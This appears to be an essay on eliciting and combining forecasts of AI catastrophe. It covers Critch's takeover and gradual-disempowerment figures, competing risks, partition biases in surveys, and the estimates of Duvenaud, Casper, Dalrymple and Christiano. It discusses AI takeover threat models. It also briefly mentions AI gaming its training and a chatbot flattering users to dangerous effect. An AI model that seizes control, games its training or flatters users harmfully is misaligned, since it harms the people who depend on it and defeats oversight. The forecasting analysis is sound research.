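Sorting by the first irreversible step is the most useful rule for deciding what to prevent. In this history, stopping the seizure in 2041 would not have put people back in charge. But the rule depends on a judgement about what people could have done, and recovery is rarely completely impossible. The forecaster therefore has to choose a threshold, such as a 5% chance of recovery, below which a loss counts as irreversible. If the chance fell to 20% in 2036 and to almost nothing in 2041, the category depends on that threshold.

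A rule based on proximate cause is easier to apply, since a historian could date the seizure of power to a particular week. A rule based on speed is most useful to people planning how to respond, because a process that takes ten years leaves time for elections and new laws. Both rules work only if everyone agrees on what the catastrophe is and when it started.

Critch's October 2024 figures follow the first rule when a takeover comes before the industrial displacement, but his explanation doesn't clearly cover the opposite order. His 35% for loss of control would include the history above, because a loss of control leads to the extinction. But he counts such cases there because nobody could prevent the rest, and that was already true in 2036. The 35% also concerns the first few AGI systems, and the systems running an army in 2041 might be much later ones.

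Combining figures that follow different rules can leave some futures out as well as count others twice. In the 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues sorted wars by proximate cause but excluded from the slow scenario any future that also contained a takeover, so the history above would not count towards that scenario. A forecaster who added the survey's share for the slow scenario to a takeover estimate sorted by first irreversible step would miss this history, because neither figure includes it.

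### What Critch's 50% is a percentage of

Critch gave a 35% chance of an early loss of control and "an additional 50%" for a gradual one, for a total of 85%. A reader who missed the word "additional" could reasonably have reached a different total.

| What the 50% might measure | Calculation | Total risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with gradual loss and no early loss of control (Critch's meaning) | 35% + 50% | 85% | 15% |
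| The chance of gradual loss, given no early loss of control | 35% + 65% × 50% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| All futures with slow displacement, including every one that starts with an early loss of control | 50%, which already includes the 35% | 50% | 50% |

A conditional estimate assumes that something else is true. To make it unconditional, the forecaster multiplies it by the probability of that assumption. In the second row, 65% of futures get past the early danger, and half of those are lost later, which adds 32.5 points.

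The same conversion works in reverse. As Critch meant the figures, 50 of the 65 percentage points that remain after the early danger end in gradual loss. He therefore thought that if people got through the arrival of AGI without losing control, they would still have about a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out gradually. A reader who sees only "35%" and "50%" could easily mistake the 50% for that chance.

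### Preventing one failure leaves the other

Causes of death compete in a similar way, and statisticians call them competing risks. If nobody could die of heart disease, some of the people saved would die of cancer or a stroke a few years later. Deaths before age 90 would therefore fall by less than the number heart disease now causes before that age.

Under Critch's estimates, people lose control early and die out in 35 of 100 possible futures, die out gradually in 50, and survive in 15. If researchers found a way to prevent every early loss of control, people in those 35 futures would still face the gradual process. If 77% of those futures failed that way too, they would add about 27 to the original 50, and the risk of dying out gradually would rise from 50% to 77%. Eliminating the 35% risk would therefore lower the total by only 8 points, from 85% to 77%.

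This result assumes that the rescued futures are as vulnerable to gradual loss as the others. We can't observe whether this is true, just as we can't observe how long someone who died of a heart attack would otherwise have lived. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

| Chance of gradual loss in the rescued futures | Total risk after preventing early loss of control | Fall in total risk |
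|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 35 points |
| 40% | 64% | 21 points |
| 77% | 77% | 8 points |
| 90% | 81.5% | 3.5 points |

The chance could be higher than 77% if the two failures have a common cause. Countries that race hard enough to lose control of their first AGI systems would probably also race to automate their economies. A technical fix that stopped the early failure would leave that rivalry in place.

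It could also be lower, depending on what prevented the early failure. A treaty strong enough to stop the race might later help governments limit automation. Better intent alignment could also help, if Davidson is right that leaders with honest advisers would change course. Critch thought the most promising way to reduce the early risk was regulation that rigidly bans uncontrolled, fully automated AI research but allows many other uses. Such a rule might do little about gradual loss, because companies could still automate mines, factories and their own management.

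The benefit of preventing a takeover also grows as people make progress on the gradual danger. If they had halved the 77%, the total risk would be 60%, and preventing early loss of control would then reduce it to 38.5%, a fall of 21.5 points. So accepting all of Critch's numbers doesn't imply that work on sudden takeover is nearly worthless.

Competing risks can also make it look as if a forecaster has changed their mind about gradual disempowerment when they haven't. A forecaster who shared Critch's numbers and then became certain that there would be no early loss of control should raise their estimate for gradual loss from 50% to 77%, even if they had learned nothing new about economies or states. To check whether they had, someone would need to ask both times for the probability of gradual loss given no early loss, and see whether it stayed at 77%.

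### What people do with causes missing from a list

Even a forecaster who sorts every possible future correctly may give a different total if the question's wording changes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a clear demonstration of this, from an experiment the three had published two years earlier. They asked college students to estimate, out of every 100 trips delayed because a car fails to start, how many delays come from each cause.

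One group saw a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Another group saw the same tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Both groups read a warning that the named causes probably didn't cover everything. If the second group had noticed the omissions, its share for "all other problems" should have been higher than the first group's by the total share the first group gave the three missing branches.

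| | Students | Professional mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" on the full tree | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Share of the three branches that the short tree omits | 39.0% | 38.1% |
| What "other" should have been on the short tree | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| What it was | 14.0% | 21.5% |

The students moved about a sixth of the missing share into "other" and spread the rest over the causes they could see. Their estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, moved about two-fifths. Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive as the students, although they moved more than twice as much. With only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, the difference is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

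In a follow-up experiment, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Omitting causes therefore distorted both the total and the share assigned to each cause.

A survey of AI risk that doesn't list gradual disempowerment may have both effects. Suppose a forecaster would give the scenario 30% of the total risk if it were listed. If the survey left it out and the forecaster behaved like the mechanics, they would put about 12 of those 30 points under "other" and could give most of the remaining 18 to named scenarios such as sudden takeover. When a later survey added the option, takeover's share would fall and the total might rise, even if the forecaster had seen no new argument.

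### Longer descriptions and separate questions

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If A is the possibility in question and B is the alternative, the judged probability of A is

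s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which they called unpacking, usually increases its support. Unpacking A therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking B lowers it.

Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 20 and "no AI catastrophe" has 80, which gives a probability of 20%. A questioner unpacks the catastrophe into takeover, gradual disempowerment and other disasters, and its combined support rises to 30. The judged probability is now 30/110, or about 27%. If the questioner also unpacks "no AI catastrophe" into stalled AI progress, successful regulation and AI that helps people, its support might rise to 120. The probability of catastrophe then returns to 20%, or 30/150. An article that describes only ways to lose control of AI could therefore raise readers' estimates even if it gave them no good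 reason to worry.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford and said she had only one condition. Half of the doctors assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

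In another experiment, each of 52 physicians in Tel Aviv estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

The man could have only one of these outcomes, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, but each gave too much weight to the one they were judging. A forecaster who added one survey's estimate of sudden takeover to another survey's estimate of gradual disempowerment would risk the same error. The sum would probably be too high even if the surveys defined the two scenarios so that they couldn't overlap.

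The error disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Some medical students in Toronto estimated the chance that a patient would survive his hospital stay, and others estimated the chance that the same patient would die during it. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This suggests asking about total risk with only two options, catastrophe and no catastrophe. The answers could still be inaccurate, since people who answered 50% to both questions would also reach 100%.

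Redelmeier and colleagues found that unpacking can change decisions too. They described a woman with a fever and headache to another group of medical students. When the description named only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named several more serious conditions. A funder who reads a longer list of AI risks might similarly pay for more research without learning that any of them is likely.

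### The pull towards an even split

The number of options on a form may also influence people's estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people start by dividing probability equally among the options, so that each of five options gets 20%. They then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. Fox and Clemen called the starting point an "ignorance prior" and the resulting bias partition dependence.

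The bias can occur even when people haven't forgotten any causes. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a test about which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. People gave no higher probability to "a school other than Wharton" when the description named Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford, but the combined probability of those schools rose when each had a separate box. People already knew that the schools existed, so the increase came from the extra boxes.

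Even specialists in probability show the bias. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to make decisions under uncertainty, how many members the society would have in five years. Some saw five ranges, only one of which was above 1,000. Others saw four ranges above 1,000 and one for 1,000 or fewer. In two similar questions, business students estimated how likely a stock index was to end the year at 4,000 or below.

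If people mix their real belief with an even split, the difference between the two groups' answers shows how much weight the even split gets. Among the society's members, the probability given by an even split differed by 60 points between the groups and the answers differed by 15, so the weight was about a quarter. This estimate is rough because it compares the median answers of different people.

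| Question | Ignorance prior in the two versions | Median answers | Weight on the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 members, judged by members | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 25% |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below, judged by business students | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 50% |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below, judged by business students | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 100% |

The students rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7 out of 10 and their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0. People relied more on the form when they knew less. Most researchers in the 2020 survey had little confidence in their answers, so the form could have influenced those answers too.

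Some of the 2020 results fit this explanation. The average shares for the named scenarios were all close to an even split, and the three of the six options that described misaligned AI had a median combined share of 50%. But disagreement among respondents could also have produced these averages. A new survey could test the explanation by offering one option for misaligned AI and five for other catastrophes. If the share for misaligned AI fell well below 50%, that would suggest the earlier figure depended heavily on the number of options describing it.

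The effect on the total could be just as large. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, but their answers give a quarter of the weight to an even split across the boxes on the form. On a form with one box for catastrophe and one for no catastrophe, they would put the risk at 27.5%. With four catastrophe boxes and one for everything else, their catastrophe answers would add up to 35%. With one catastrophe box and four for different good outcomes, they would answer 20%.

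The wording of a single question can also suggest different categories. In an experiment described by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, students gave a 30% chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. When the question was instead whether the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several of the experiments behind this finding with 603 Americans. They mostly found a weaker version of the effect, and no consistent effect on choices between bets. The bias therefore seems real, but the original studies probably exaggerate its size in everyday questions.

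### A better question

A survey can avoid most of these errors by asking for the total first and then dividing it:

1. **State the catastrophe and the date.** For example, "How likely is it that, by the end of 2100, human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential will have become unavoidable because of AI?" The question should say whether the date applies to the point of no return or to the final outcome. In Critch's forecast, these could be ten years apart or more.
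2. **Ask for the total before showing any scenarios.** This limits the effect of a long list of disasters. Since a yes-or-no question may pull answers towards 50%, some respondents should also see a version that divides the good outcomes into several boxes.
3. **Ask for shares of that total.** Respondents imagine 100 futures in which the catastrophe has happened and divide them among sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment, war, misuse and "other". Tversky and Koehler found that sums went less far over 100% when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.
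4. **Give one sorting rule for every category.** For example, respondents could place each future under the process that first reduced the chance of recovery below 5%.
5. **Ask about the rescued futures.** "If people had prevented every sudden takeover, in how many of those futures would they have lost their influence gradually?" The shares alone can't answer this.

Some bias would remain, because respondents would still divide their shares among a fixed set of boxes. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a way to reduce this bias, based on a model in which people mix their evidence with an even split across the boxes, and reports preliminary evidence that the method works. A simpler precaution is to give two groups of respondents different sets of boxes and publish both results.

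The survey should then multiply the shares by the total and show respondents the result. Someone who gives a total of 30% and shares of 50% for takeover, 30% for gradual disempowerment and 20% for everything else has estimated those risks at 15%, 9% and 6%. If they want to raise the 9% to 15%, the interviewer can ask whether the extra 6 points should come from the other catastrophes or from futures they had considered safe.

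## What people who took up the idea did with their estimates

The figures below don't show whether gradual disempowerment raised anyone's estimate, because that would take a breakdown from before January 2025 and another from after by the same person. Andrew Critch published a breakdown in October 2024, before the name existed, and other people have mostly given totals. But several of them said enough to show whether the idea was new to them, and for most of them it wasn't.

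| Person | Before the 2025 paper | Later statement | What happened to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Duvenaud | Described much the same danger in 2022, without a figure | 70–80% for "doom" by 2100 | Idea already familiar, change in total unknown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Had argued a version of it for some time | The baseline for worlds that survive faster threats | Already counted |
| David Krueger | Co-wrote ARCHES in 2020 | Extinction "more likely than not" without a change of course (2024 or later) | Probably already counted |
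| Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas | Unknown | Co-wrote the 2025 paper, which has no estimate of its own | Unknown |
| Stephen Casper | Started from Bostrom's account in 2018, moved away from it in 2022 and 2023 | 5–10%, with gradual disempowerment as the main scenario | Unknown, perhaps reallocation |
| David Dalrymple | In the seventies in 2022 | Under 5% | Already expected, but mostly not counted as doom |
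| Paul Christiano | 22% for takeover, 46% for any irreversible failure | "High risk" of takeover within three years | Already counted |

### Duvenaud's 70–80%

In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%, by which he meant a world where he could see that almost everything he valued had been destroyed. This could happen without everyone dying. In his example, people survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions two meanings of "doom", extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Duvenaud's definition is broader than both because a civilisation of machines could thrive without anything he values.

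Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between acute and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only the total. Elsewhere in the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he said the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment, which continues until machines make up much of the military or people have lost touch with the institutions of the state. Then something faster happens, such as a coup or a failure of alignment. A forecaster who classifies futures by proximate cause would call this acute, while one who classifies them by the first irreversible step might call it gradual, so the 70–80% total could be divided in very different ways.

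Duvenaud's figure was so high because of competition. He thinks every kind of animal has had to die out or evolve into something its ancestors would have found alien, and that people will too unless they manage something no group of beings has managed before. If he thought a future full of thriving but alien beings was good, his figure would drop to 5–10%, the chance he gives to a stable world power that gets its values mostly wrong. So roughly 60 to 75 percentage points of his total come from futures in which competition leads to something else replacing people. Wiblin expected instead that one group would take over or the main powers would negotiate a settlement. Duvenaud admitted that his intuitions on this question were weak and that nobody should take them very seriously, although most of his estimate depends on them.

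Shapira (2025), in *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*, gave a higher figure for Duvenaud that April. Both figures came after the paper, so the difference between them isn't evidence of the paper's effect on his estimate. He may have had another definition in mind or just picked a slightly different number.

In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (February 2022), Gates asked what the world would look like in fifty years or more. Duvenaud predicted that most people would be economically marginal even before AI clearly surpassed them, because the incentive to replace unreliable humans is so strong. He said that civilisation still needed people to run it, and that people who stopped being useful would lose their power. He had read Christiano and Critch, and thought that by the time people recognised the danger, switching the systems off would do too much economic damage. These are some of the main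 steps of the 2025 argument.

Asked how likely a great future was, he gave Gates no probability and said that whatever took over would have a great time, while people today would struggle to preserve their values. So he had already considered gradual disempowerment before 2025, but he could have become more confident in it later, perhaps while writing the paper or while leading a safety team at Anthropic. In 2022 he called his fifty-year picture "pretty optimistic", since many people are stuck in terrible jobs. That might suggest he has become gloomier, though in 2025 he still expected a comfortable period before the worst danger.

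### Mowshowitz, Krueger and the other co-authors

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper as a better statement of something he had been trying to say "for a while now, with little success". He divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, if they succeed, they have to keep control of the future even though AI is better than they are at almost everything. Someone who gives a 50% chance of failing Phase 1, and a 60% chance of failing Phase 2 after that, has a total chance of failure of 80%. A reader who had thought only about Phase 1 might therefore go from 50% to 80%, but Mowshowitz already had both phases in mind, so the paper gave him no reason to raise his estimate.

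He expects Phase 2 to go badly because, he argues, governments that can't agree to pause the development of AI are even less likely to limit its use, which would mean restraining every firm, country and individual that gains from it. Evidence that governments cannot cooperate should therefore raise a forecaster's risk estimates for both phases. A forecaster who had raised only the Phase 1 estimate during a race between AI companies would have further risk to add on hearing about Phase 2.

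In ARCHES, five years before the paper, Krueger had described an economy that could run without people. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, argued that it was not crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. He recalled that before 2012, when deep learning began to transform the field, he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. Some of the growth in his concern must have come from watching AI improve, since someone who doesn't expect human-level AI has little reason to worry about either route.

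Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. In Imagining the Digital Future's *mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the 2025 paper's co-authors also thinks it could be "more likely than not" that people are completely disempowered and die out, either quickly, through a rogue AI, or more gradually. This estimate doesn't separate the two routes. A total of 55%, for example, could be 50 points for the quick route and 5 for the gradual one, or the reverse.

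Both statements also assume that nobody changes course. If a forecaster gives 55% on that assumption but sees a 40% chance that governments will act and remove the danger, their overall estimate is 33%. The overall estimate could later fall because they had become more hopeful about governments, even if they still gave 55% without government action.

Kulveit ranks the two risks in much the same order as Mowshowitz, but that ranking doesn't give a probability for either. The 2025 paper doesn't show whether Kulveit or Raymond Douglas changed their estimates while writing it.

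One of the clearest figures for how much to add comes from a sceptic, Tom Davidson. He guessed that the risk of losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth of the combined risk from extreme concentration of power and misaligned AI. Someone who put that combined risk at 30% would therefore add about 3 percentage points. This would not double-count misalignment risk, because Davidson's category excludes misaligned AI by definition. But we can't tell from his guess whether he had previously left such futures out.

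### Two low estimates

In June 2026 Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards and was about to join the Harvard Kennedy School, told Shapira that his p(doom) was between 5% and 10%. His main scenario was gradual disempowerment, in which people become idle and incapable and depend for income on a ruling class that could turn against them. He was much less worried about a rogue system that improves itself within days.

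Of the people in the table, Casper comes closest to describing a reallocation. He entered the field in 2018 after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and says his early views were fairly mainstream. In 2022 and 2023 he came to think that the difficulty of governing AI might matter more than the lack of technical tools. Several incidents in 2025 and early 2026 strengthened that view. A version of ChatGPT flattered its users so much that it sometimes encouraged suicide. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network, praised Hitler and later let users undress people in photographs. Casper says researchers knew by the end of 2023 how to prevent all of this. For every catastrophe that a careful developer could not have foreseen, he now expects ten or a hundred from people who skip known precautions or want to do harm.

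This resembles the shift among the 69% in the 2020 survey who had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario. But without a figure from 2018, we can't tell whether Casper's total rose, fell or stayed the same. The 2025 paper can't have started his shift, which began earlier. He also spoke of existential risk at one point in the interview and extinction at another, although a population that was alive but idle and powerless might count only as an existential risk.

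Casper expects the risk in any given year to peak at a low level and decline slowly. Someone who fears a sudden takeover would expect a high peak around the time AI becomes capable of one. This difference could help tell the two views apart later. Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next 75 years. One puts 8 of those 10 points in the first ten years, and the other spreads all 10 evenly across the 75 years. If ten years pass without a catastrophe and nothing else changes their minds, the first should lower their estimate for the remaining years to about 2%, and the second to about 9%.

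In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, David Dalrymple put his p(doom) at less than 5%, even though he called the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "100% inevitable". He expects that in about a hundred years they will have no power even as a group. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad, because he doesn't believe people need power to flourish, and he expects their AI successors to seem like saints or angels.

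Dalrymple is also the only person here with totals from both before and after January 2025. Claude Fable 5, an AI model that helps produce the show, wrote an introduction to the episode that puts his 2022 figure somewhere in the seventies. This is weaker evidence than a figure in his own words. If that figure is right, his estimate fell by at least 65 points, and gradual disempowerment had little to do with it. He says he has expected people to lose power for as long as he can remember, an idea he took from Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. But his opinion of AI systems changed. For years he had tested new models for signs of wisdom, and in 2025 they began to give good answers. He admits he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else.

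His total still includes a small part of the gradual scenario. The episode's notes list five dangers that make up the last few per cent, and one is competition for land between solar farms and food production. That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

Dalrymple and Duvenaud both expect people to be powerless by default, yet their total risk estimates are at least 65 percentage points apart. Part of the gap comes from values, since Duvenaud counts the replacement of people as doom even if their successors are interesting. They also disagree about what those successors would be like. Duvenaud expects competition to favour beings that care only about growth, while Dalrymple thinks sufficiently intelligent systems will discover that cooperation is the best strategy. Better evidence on how AI systems treat those who have nothing to offer them might narrow this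 second disagreement.

### Christiano's figures and his later warnings

In 2023, two years before gradual disempowerment was named, Christiano published an unusually detailed set of estimates. They covered the period up to about ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that people built takes over | 15% |
| AI that earlier AI systems built takes over | 7% |
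| Most people die for other reasons | 9% |
| People irreversibly damage the future in some other way, such as driving themselves crazy | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Gradual loss of control has no row of its own, but it fits within the existing rows. Christiano considers catastrophic versions of his slow scenario from 2019 a kind of misaligned power-seeking, so they belong in the first two rows. Disempowerment by obedient AI would fit best in the last. Anyone who added a separate 20% for gradual disempowerment to his 46% would therefore count many futures twice.

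He warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise. He said they had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. A change of five or ten points would be too small to detect against that variation, so if he had published a second table in 2026 with a slightly higher total, nobody could have told whether the 2025 paper had changed his mind.

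His recent warnings are about takeover. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would develop relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". At a lecture in Toronto that November, according to Forbes Australia, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

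Between 2019 and 2026, Paul Christiano shifted his emphasis from how ordinary the approach to disaster might look to how soon it might end. The record doesn't show that he abandoned his slow scenario for the sudden one he criticised in 2019. His post that year already ended with a rapid collapse, and he soon agreed with Carl Shulman that a robot takeover might follow the slow phase within about a year. In 2023 he gave takeover more probability than any other kind of failure. In Toronto he still blamed training that rewards AI systems for scoring well when it should reward them for helping people, as he had in 2019.

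A forecaster's warning about the next few years can also become more urgent while their estimate of the total risk stays the same. Suppose they always give a 22% chance that AI will take over soon after people build powerful AI, whenever that is. If they see a 5% chance that people will build it in the next three years, their three-year risk of takeover is about 1%. If faster progress raises the 5% to 70%, the three-year risk rises to about 15%, but the total is still 22%.

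Some evidence suggests that Christiano has changed his risk estimate as well as his timing. Axios reported that he wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment I expect we will permanently lose control of it". "I expect" suggests a probability above 50%. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover by AI that people had built at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. The 2026 condition seems less extreme, since companies could try hard and still fall short of robust alignment, yet his probability seems at least as high. But the two statements may concern AI of different abilities, so the comparison only suggests that his estimate rose.

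### Surveys that ask for one number

Surveys might show a change in the average estimate even if individuals don't publish their earlier views, but the best-known survey question hides it. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so the answers nominally included gradual disempowerment before it had a name. With the same beliefs about the future, Dalrymple could answer under 5% if he didn't consider the loss of power severe and close to 100% if he did.

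Repeating the survey question could still be useful. Researchers who had considered its full wording the first time should not raise their estimates just because they heard the term "gradual disempowerment". If researchers who learned of the argument after 2025 gave higher totals than before, many of them had probably pictured only extinction or a violent takeover the first time, or the argument had persuaded them that a familiar danger was more likely. The survey would need to contact the same people and ask when they first heard of gradual disempowerment.

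The organisers of the February 2026 summit on existential risk also asked for a single risk figure, but they asked separately about priorities. Of the respondents, 73% wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This shows concern about dangers other than rogue AI, but respondents could want more resources for a neglected problem without thinking it had become more likely.

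The informal forum poll on the meaning of "doom" came closer to a useful split, but it separated scenarios by outcome and not by how they came about. A sudden takeover that left everyone alive would count as disempowerment, and a slow industrial process that ended in famine would count as mass loss of life. To show how people revised their estimates, a survey would have to separate the routes as well.

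### Faster progress as another cause

Even a matched pair of breakdowns would be hard to interpret, because so much else has changed since January 2025. Axios says a single year of progress dramatically changed the background to p(doom) estimates, as AI systems became far better at working alone, at hacking and at speeding up AI research. Someone who read the 2025 paper that January and raised their estimate in September 2026 could have been responding to any of these advances.

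Faster progress could transform an estimate for the next three years, as in the example above, but it should matter much less to Duvenaud's estimate for 2100. In 2022 he guessed that expensive AI would match people at some expert work within five or ten years, and that cheaper computing would change everything five or ten years after that. He allowed another ten or twenty years for error. Even on his slowest timeline, the change would come in the early 2060s, leaving almost four decades for things to go wrong before 2100. If his total estimate has risen a great deal since 2022, the earlier arrival of advanced AI alone doesn't explain the increase well.

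Among the summit's respondents, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. In a simple linear model, differences in timing would account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, so people who agreed about when AGI would arrive still disagreed about how risky it would be.

The same progress can also push estimates in opposite directions. The models of 2025 and 2026 convinced Dalrymple that AI was becoming wise, and his estimate fell. Christiano saw AI approaching a rapid cycle of self-improvement while learning to game its training, and he warned of a takeover within three years. If someone lowered their total estimate by 65 points for Dalrymple's reasons and added 5 for gradual disempowerment, the published figures would show only a fall of 60.
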